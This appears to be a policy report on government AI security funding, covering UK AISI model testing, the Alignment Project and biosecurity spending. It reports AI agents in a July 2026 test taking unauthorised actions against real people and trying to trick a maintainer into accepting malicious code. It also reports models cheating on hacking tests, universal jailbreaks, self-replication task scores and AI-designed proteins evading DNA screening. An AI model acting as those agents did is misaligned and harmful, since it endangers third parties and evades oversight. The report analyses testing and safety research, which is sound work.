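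The two companies told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics, which researchers chose to withstand future quantum computers. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, made a similar appeal to all organisations (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat.

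Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and didn't name the affected algorithms. More detail might have helped attackers repeat the discovery, but without it, an organisation can't tell which of its systems to change first. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the findings affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Bloomingbit, the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

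Anthropic and OpenAI argue that having AI models look for such weaknesses is justified despite the apparent risk, because people trust cryptography that has survived attempts to break it and because finding flaws early gives defenders time to act. The argument is strong if rivals would soon have found the same flaws. It also depends on the companies keeping the findings secret and preventing others from using their models to repeat the work. Both companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

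NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, before anyone announced the flaws in the older methods they replace. The new findings don't affect these standards. But two computers can use a new method only if both support it, and old methods may be built into bank cards, factory controllers and forgotten software. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several more years migrating their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems sooner.

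*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the whole system. This would shorten the next migration too, whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

Even a fast migration can't protect encrypted data that has been copied beforehand. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If someone copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2025, a new algorithm installed in 2027 won't protect that copy.

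## What have public testing and alignment research programmes produced?

Government testers have found flaws in the safeguards of leading AI models, and developers have fixed at least some of them. The tests also provide one of the best public records of how quickly models are gaining dangerous abilities. Alignment research grants have produced less so far, mainly because most of the British money went to projects that began in 2026.

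### How a government tests a model

Testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release, and companies in Britain and the United States give it voluntarily. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American centre test their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their agreements from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

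An ordinary customer sees only a model's answers, and the company may close the account after a few suspicious requests. Government testers can get much more access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI unfinished versions of its safeguards and a model with some protections removed. It also let testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and switched off account bans. With this access, which real attackers lack, AISI could find flaws sooner, including some that an outsider might never have found.

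The testers then choose a threat and break it into tasks. To learn whether a model could help someone attack a company, AISI gives it short puzzles that each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. It also puts the model in a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent has to carry out a long attack without help. In biology, AISI asks models open-ended questions, has them write laboratory instructions, and compares people who use an AI model with people who have only the internet. Separately, specialists try to break the model's safeguards.

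AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a human baseline for judging models' scores on AISI's biology questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models scored roughly 61%, which is about 60% higher. AISI usually runs each task ten times, because a model may succeed once and then fail.

The testers report what they found to the developer, which can reproduce a flaw, change the safeguard and ask them to test it again. AISI doesn't publish its most dangerous tasks, which keeps them from attackers but also prevents other researchers from checking them.

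### What AISI has found

The *Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Some of its main results were:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved, late 2023 | 50% solved, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40% solved, mid-2025 |
| Biology questions | 40% below experts, 2022 | 60% above experts, 2025 |
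| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% solved, early 2023 | Over 60% solved, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to break biology safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

The self-replication tasks test skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. The models did well at getting money and computing power but badly at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

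The last row of the table compares two models, so it doesn't show that safeguards improved everywhere. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Some recent models could be broken with simple, publicly available attacks. More capable models were hardly any better protected, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Stronger safeguards came from companies' work on them, most of which went into preventing biological misuse.

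AISI also studied whether AI helps people without scientific training. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that just over half of the AI group did. Carrying out a feasible plan is harder than writing one.

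By May 2026 some of the hacking tests had become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length doubled every eight months, but in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with not quite threefold at the earlier rate.

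Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. AISI couldn't say by how much, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

On the cyber ranges, which had no one defending them, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. It completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

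Test scores can also be too low or too high. When AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Cheating can inflate scores, because a model that reaches the answer by a route the testers didn't intend may lack the skill they wanted to measure. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

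### What developers changed

The clearest example of a repair comes from the American centre. In July 2025 its staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for a customer, and found two new flaws. They at first thought the product's other protections made these flaws useless to attackers, but by combining them with an attack on the AI model itself, they got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

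From May to August 2025, AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, meeting OpenAI's engineers about once a week. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some and retrained its monitoring models in response to others. By the end, AISI's experts needed sophisticated methods to get past the safeguards and set off many warnings while developing an attack, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

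AISI and the American centre tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that watch for harmful requests and answers. One universal jailbreak hid harmful conversations from the classifiers. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that one, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

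These accounts come from companies that want to look responsible, although NIST also said that the tests led both to make concrete security improvements. The companies chose which cases to describe, and neither listed every reported flaw and its outcome, so outsiders can't calculate what share the companies fixed. It is also hard to know which flaws the companies' own testers would have found. OpenAI said its safeguard-testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours in total.

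Still, a small government team found serious flaws that the companies had missed, and the companies fixed them. Few other safety programmes have such direct evidence that public spending made a product safer.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI has had to repair its own methods too. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a machine that was running a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in the test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and trick a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The agents' activity had begun three days before AISI discovered the problem. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery and found no evidence of real-world harm.

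AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rate for Mythos 5 isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would take such actions elsewhere, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

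The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. They had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But in other runs an agent behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the agents live. AISI had also assumed that a model with alignment training wouldn't need to be told to leave real people alone, so the agents were given no such instruction.

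AISI is now limiting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The incident also led to new research. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The incident is a reason to fund testers' own security, because an evaluation that gives a powerful model open internet access can create the danger it was meant to measure.

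### The Alignment Project

AISI set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay outside researchers to study how to build models that behave reliably, which is harder than finding flaws in them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said at the time that alignment research wasn't keeping up with AI development, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The fund began with just over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers fall into three groups:

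- **Public bodies:** the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA, the British agency for speculative research.
- **Companies:** Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.
- **Research organisations, charities and investors:** the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

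AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and AISI funded 60 projects, about one in 13 of the original applications. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million in funding averages £450,000 per project. Researchers could also get cloud computing and advice from AISI's staff.

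AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to work on either how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, or how to design a system that doesn't try. Researchers could draw on fields such as cryptography, complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, or develop better tests. Complexity theory, for instance, includes methods for checking a powerful computer's work with a much weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise an AI model that was better than they were at most tasks. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI says it deliberately chose areas it thinks other safety researchers underrate.

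One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its Scientist AI system. One part of the system proposes explanations and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. The system also tracks the sources of its information to help it separate facts from opinions. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and AISI's announcement doesn't explain how it handled that conflict of interest.

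Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI systems. An employer who can't watch an employee all day can still choose rules that make honest work the employee's best option. Bergemann and Morris want to design similar rules for AI systems, making use of the fact that a developer, unlike an employer, can decide what the system remembers and forgets.

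At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Many different sets of weights can do equally well on the training data, and developers can't easily predict which set they will get. Silverstein helped invent a method that reaches different sets with known probabilities. The project will test whether the method works on larger models and whether developers could use it to steer training towards safer models.

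In February 2026 AISI and the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI later wrote on the project's website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (AISI's *The Alignment Project*). A year's gap could set back a young field. A researcher who had prepared a proposal for the summer may have taken another job, and the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out in the first round had no second round to apply to.

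### Smaller grants and Safeguarded AI

AISI's first grant scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, focused on the settings where people use AI rather than on the models themselves. A model that works well in a laboratory could still cause trouble if many banks relied on it and it made the same mistake at all of them. AISI chose 20 projects on risks like this in areas such as finance, health care and energy. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million.

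The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits for work on AI misuse, cyberattacks and stronger safeguards. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants should propose research that wouldn't happen without the money. This condition is sensible, but AISI has to rely on applicants' own claims that they meet it.

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million, about twice the size of the Alignment Project, to test a single idea, that formal verification could provide guarantees about what an AI system does. Suppose an AI system helps to run an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise list of rules, such as that no line may carry more current than it can bear. The AI system then proposes a plan, with a proof that the plan breaks none of the rules according to the model. A small, simple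 program checks the proof and rejects the plan if it finds an error. People have to trust the checker, the model and the rules, but not the AI system.

As in other formal verification, a proof can fail to guarantee safety if the model omits something important. A plan could still cause a blackout, for example, if the model of the grid omits heatwaves. The method suits engineered systems with well-understood physics better than a chatbot that gives medical advice, because nobody has a mathematical model of all the ways a conversation might affect a person.

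ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop specialised AI for writing such models and proofs. It dropped that plan in late 2025 because general-purpose models had improved so quickly at mathematics and programming that a specialised one seemed less necessary. ARIA has since put more emphasis on tools that let people and general-purpose models write specifications and check proofs together. The change probably saved money, since AI companies had already paid for much of what ARIA was about to buy, and it is a good argument for funding long programmes in stages.

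### Does the money turn into progress?

It is too early to tell what most of the alignment grants have produced. According to its guidance for applicants, AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report reaching agreed milestones, so much of the £27 million may still be unspent. Paying in arrears avoids spending public money on projects that never start, but a small non-profit has to cover the first month's salaries itself unless AISI makes an exception.

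Reaching a milestone shows that a team did the work it promised, but not that the work made any AI model safer. A mathematician might meet every deadline and prove that a promising method can't work. Other researchers could then stop trying it, but developers would have nothing to adopt.

AISI could learn more about the effect of its grants by tracking the applicants it turned down. Some of the 41 unsuccessful teams on the shortlist must have scored almost as well as the weakest winners. If the winners just above the cutoff later produced much more than the teams just below it, the grants were probably the reason. If both groups did about equally well, other funders may have supported the rejected teams, and AISI's money would have added little. The comparison would be rough with so few projects near the cutoff, but it would cost very little.

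The most direct test of success is whether developers use the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all back the Alignment Project, which gives them some reason to consider its findings but doesn't commit them to adopting any.

### Can AI agents do the research?

AI agents may ease the shortage of alignment researchers. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that they can do part of the job.

In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten failures they worked on in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

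The study measured how far an agent could improve a score that people had already defined. This suits agents because they can try a method, check the score and try again many times. The study didn't measure whether they could discover a failure that nobody had thought to test for. It also didn't show that the same methods would work on a frontier model, which might behave well only because it recognises the test.

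The second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested how well AI models choose what to work on by asking them to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' judgements 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time.

A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 correct answers. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the best model was probably better than chance, but not by much. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

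*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed. A model could in principle disagree with them and be right, but nobody has shown this. A funder that let today's models choose among 800 applications would be choosing almost at random.

Once researchers have found a failure and built a good test for it, paying for compute to run AI agents may be the cheapest way to reduce that failure. Programmes like the Alignment Project pay people to find new failures and design better tests, work that may become more valuable as agents improve.

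### Who controls what testers publish?

A public testing body is most useful if it can publish bad news. In the United States, that ability weakened during 2026.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government carried out the order. The White House replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

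Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House that month to ask that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but argued that open results help other researchers. He also said the centre had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The centre was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The article also says that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April,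 the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings that embarrassed the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks and would maintain American leadership.

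Despite the halt in publication, the centre and AISI released their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 after the June order. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but if the centre published only the weaknesses of foreign models, it would be of little help to an American hospital choosing between American ones.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But testers can publish a score and the method behind it while withholding the dangerous task, as AISI usually does.

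Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The NSA's director helps to set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check these assessments. Their staff can handle classified material and don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the government.

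AISI isn't fully independent either. It is a directorate of a government ministry, it relies on companies for access to unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to its Alignment Project. A harsh public report could put its access to models at risk, and the *Trends Report* avoided comparing named developers. But AISI has since published results for named models from both companies, and it disclosed its own July failure within weeks. Its publishing record is much better than the American centre's, but a future minister could change that, because no law guarantees AISI access to models or the right to publish.

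### From "safety" to "security"

Britain and America both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain did so in February, just after an AI summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, *How AI safety is dying in government*, 2025). America followed in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

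Critics feared the institutes would now ignore harms that involve no attacker, such as an AI system that treats some groups unfairly. The British government reinforced this fear when it said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will harm national security too, because threats and hazards interact. An unreliable model in a military system can cause a disaster even if no enemy attacks it, and its faults give an enemy more to exploit.

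They have a more fundamental objection to how institutes such as AISI test models. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft for particular conditions, against a level of risk society has agreed to accept. Testing a general-purpose model on general tasks can't show that it is safe for any one job. For example, AISI found that experts took seven hours to break one safeguard. That safeguard is stronger than one that took ten minutes to break, but nobody has decided how many hours would be enough. The same criticism applied to AISI before it changed its name.

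The case for the change is that a small institute has to choose which risks to study. Universities and charities can study biased hiring software, but few can test whether an unreleased model helps with biological weapons, because that requires secret information and the developer's trust. A focus on security may also protect an institute's budget from politicians who associate "safety" with regulation or censorship.

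The remit of Britain's AISI seems to have narrowed less than the critics feared. Since the change, AISI has studied how chatbots inform voters, how they persuade people, why they flatter users and whether people come to depend on them emotionally. It has also created the Alignment Project, which deals with models that misbehave without an attacker. AISI's publication list has no title about discrimination, but that was already true in the year before the change.

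The American centre has changed more. Losing its directors and being ordered to stop publishing affected it more than the change of name did.

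## How does research money strengthen defences against biological threats?

Research money can help health services notice an outbreak sooner, make dangerous DNA harder to buy, and shorten the wait for tests, drugs and vaccines. AI speeds up parts of this work, but people still have to collect samples and run trials. How much AI adds to the biological threat is much less certain. The largest public trial found no significant effect from mid-2025 models. But developers now treat some of their newer models as dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

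### Why biology gets the most money

The National AI Biosecurity Initiative gets £165 million, about 40% of the £415 million for security in Britain's October 2026 package. HM Treasury didn't explain why it divided the money this way.

A pandemic can do more damage than almost any other disaster. According to the UK government's July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, biological risks "regularly top" the National Risk Register, the official list of dangers to the country. Companies have little reason to pay for defences such as monitoring a city's sewage, because they would earn little from them. Biological research is also expensive because it needs laboratories as well as programmers.

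British ministers had already announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres and around £1 billion for pandemic preparedness. The new initiative equals about 6% of that total.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

According to the Cabinet Office, the lab gets £100 million of the initiative's money and will develop AI tools for other organisations to use. The Cabinet Office says the first tools will detect new biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

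The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The Cabinet Office compares it to AISI, but AISI is part of a ministry. A body outside government may be able to hire scientists faster and accept donations more easily. The conditions that ministers attach to the grant will determine whether the public can see how the lab spends the money. The government named no director, site or start date when it announced the lab (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

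Its public partners include the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It will also advise the medicines regulator on regulating medicines designed by AI. Google DeepMind's scientists will join some research projects, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will share its AI models for biology.

OpenAI has promised £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Neither pledge includes cash. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the programme through which OpenAI will give vetted groups access. The programme offers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, which may help a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions a public chatbot would refuse.

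The initiative's other £65 million is not for the lab but for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. The Treasury didn't say how much each will get. The lab and this other work depend on each other, since a program that recognises an unfamiliar virus is useless if nobody collects samples for it to analyse.

### Spotting an outbreak early

Most medical tests look for one particular disease, so a flu test won't find a new virus. Metagenomic sequencing can find one because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, whether from a patient or from sewage. Software compares the sequences with those of known organisms, and scientists investigate anything that is unfamiliar or spreading unusually fast.

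AI is most useful for analysing the data. The UK Health Security Agency already uses it to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might infect people. Other British researchers are developing AI tools to recognise engineered organisms.

The UK government reports that 18 National Health Service sites are setting up sequencing to diagnose severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days with standard tests. In a national pilot last winter, sequencing found a possible microbial cause of the illness in over 90% of about 900 samples. These results show that the method works in hospitals, but they don't yet show that it has stopped an outbreak.

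Sewage can reveal infections in people who never see a doctor. Britain has built a system to collect and analyse wastewater at 31 sites, but the tests so far have targeted 12 priority pathogens. These tests would miss a new pathogen unless the laboratory also sequenced the samples.

Detecting an outbreak even a little earlier can make a big difference. If infections double every three days, a warning that comes 12 days earlier reaches officials when there are 100 cases instead of 1,600. Detection can't prevent the first infections, however, and the benefit of the earlier warning is lost if officials wait 12 days to act.

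### Screening DNA orders

Scientists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff can check the customer and refuse the order.

AI could weaken this defence by redesigning a harmful protein so that its DNA no longer looks like anything on the list. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, 2025) tested how serious this problem was. The researchers came from Microsoft, DNA companies and developers of screening software.

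Researchers used AI to create more than 70,000 digital variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through several screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool caught only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

Most of the developers then upgraded their software, which raised average detection to 72% of all variants. Average detection reached 97% among the variants that computer predictions suggested were most likely to work, according to the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 97% figure is not directly comparable with the 23% figure, which is one tool's result on a wider set of variants.

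The 97% is also a share of predicted threats. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear whether the variants would still have been harmful, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes. Some of the 3% that got through might have been harmless.

Still, this is a good example of defensive research that people adopted. The researchers found a weakness, worked with the people who could fix it, and measured the improvement. An upgrade to one screening program can protect every DNA company that uses it.

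Screening only helps if companies do it. The British government has issued guidance on screening, and ministers are deciding whether to make it a legal requirement. Screening also doesn't protect against natural outbreaks or pathogens that a laboratory already holds. Future AI tools may create a harder problem by designing harmful proteins that don't resemble any known one. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge.

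James Diggans, who co-wrote the *Science* study and works for the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. With so few attempts, funders can't judge screening by counting the attacks it stops, so they have to rely on tests like the one in the study.

### Tests, drugs and vaccines

Countries including Britain support the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. AI can suggest which part of a virus a vaccine should target, or search existing drugs for one that might work. Existing drugs can be ready sooner because doctors already know a lot about their side effects.

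AI can do less to speed up the slowest steps of vaccine development. In January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so even an instant design would have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, after trials and the start of large-scale manufacturing.

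AI might save more time by helping scientists design vaccines before an outbreak. In 2026 a team at the University of Cambridge developed what the UK government calls the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team wants it to protect against a whole family of viruses, beginning with coronaviruses, even after they mutate. If it works, much of the testing could be finished before the next coronavirus appears, although scientists couldn't test it against that virus until then.

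Money for factories and testing laboratories may matter as much as better models. Britain's new Amplify laboratory, for instance, should be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours once fully operational. Even countermeasures that arrive quickly can't help people who have already fallen seriously ill.

### How much does AI add to the threat?

The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Participants worked on a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, without human guidance, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

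Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

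The trial couldn't settle this because too few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, for example from 6.6% to about 12%. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum didn't control the design, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

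Developers have reached more worrying conclusions about some of their models. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology, and added stronger safeguards. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new types of weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

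These judgements and the trial's findings can both be right, mainly because they concern different models. Participants in the trial used models from mid-2025, and they got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. Claude Opus 5.5 came out more than a year later.

The trial also measured how much AI helped an average beginner, but a developer has to consider the most capable person who might misuse its model. Someone with scientific training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

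Developers also add safeguards before they are certain that a model is dangerous. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added the safeguards as a precaution. A company can reasonably do this when a mistake could kill many people.

A funder can't treat "no significant difference" as "no risk", because even a modest effect could be worth guarding against. Suppose untrained people had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that cost $10 trillion. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the expected loss would rise by $400 million a year. If AI multiplied it by 2.6, the expected loss would rise by $1.6 billion a year. The starting probability is invented, and the trial tested separate tasks, not whether anyone could carry out an attack.

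### The benefit against natural outbreaks

Much of this spending would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. A sequencing machine can identify a new virus whether it came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an attacker. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* includes all three in its definition of a biological threat.

Natural outbreaks also give health services regular practice. In 2026, Britain used its Biothreats Radar, which combines data on disease outbreaks, during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. A defence used only against AI-assisted attacks might go untested for decades, so its faults could remain unnoticed until an attack.

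Biosecurity spending is a poor measure of how much a government is doing about AI risk, because much of the benefit can come from protection against natural outbreaks. Suppose a surveillance system costs £50 million a year and reduces losses from every kind of outbreak by 5%. If natural outbreaks cost the country an average of £4 billion a year and AI-assisted attacks £200 million, the system saves £210 million a year. It is well worth building, but only £10 million of the saving comes from lower AI risk, which is a fifth of the system's cost.

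Officials deciding whether to build the system should count the full £210 million, but anyone comparing it with other ways to reduce AI risk, such as testing models, should count only the £10 million. If a government labels the whole system "AI security", its spending on AI risk will look much larger than it is. This is less of a problem for DNA screening, because nearly all its benefit comes from preventing deliberate misuse.

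## How are resources divided between domestic work and international cooperation?

Governments spend most of their itemised AI security money on domestic work, and the sums they clearly set aside for international cooperation are small. The true split is uncertain because budgets rarely report it and some useful cooperation costs very little.

### Sorting the money

A budget usually lists the organisation that receives the money, not the people who will benefit. If a British team publishes a test for dangerous AI models, Canada can use it for free, but the whole cost appears as British domestic spending. A fair count has to classify spending by both where the work takes place and who can use the result, which gives four categories: work done at home for national use, work done at home and published, grants to researchers abroad, and institutions that several countries share.

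The table sorts the security money in Britain's October 2026 package and Budget in this way.

| Item | Sum | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | At home, for national use |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | At home, for national use |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | At home, for national use |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | At home, for national use |
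| Cyber security of public services | £24 million | At home, for national use |
| AISI | £120 million | Unclear: could pay for secret tests, published research, foreign grants or shared institutions |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Unclear: at home, but ministers haven't said which tools it will share |

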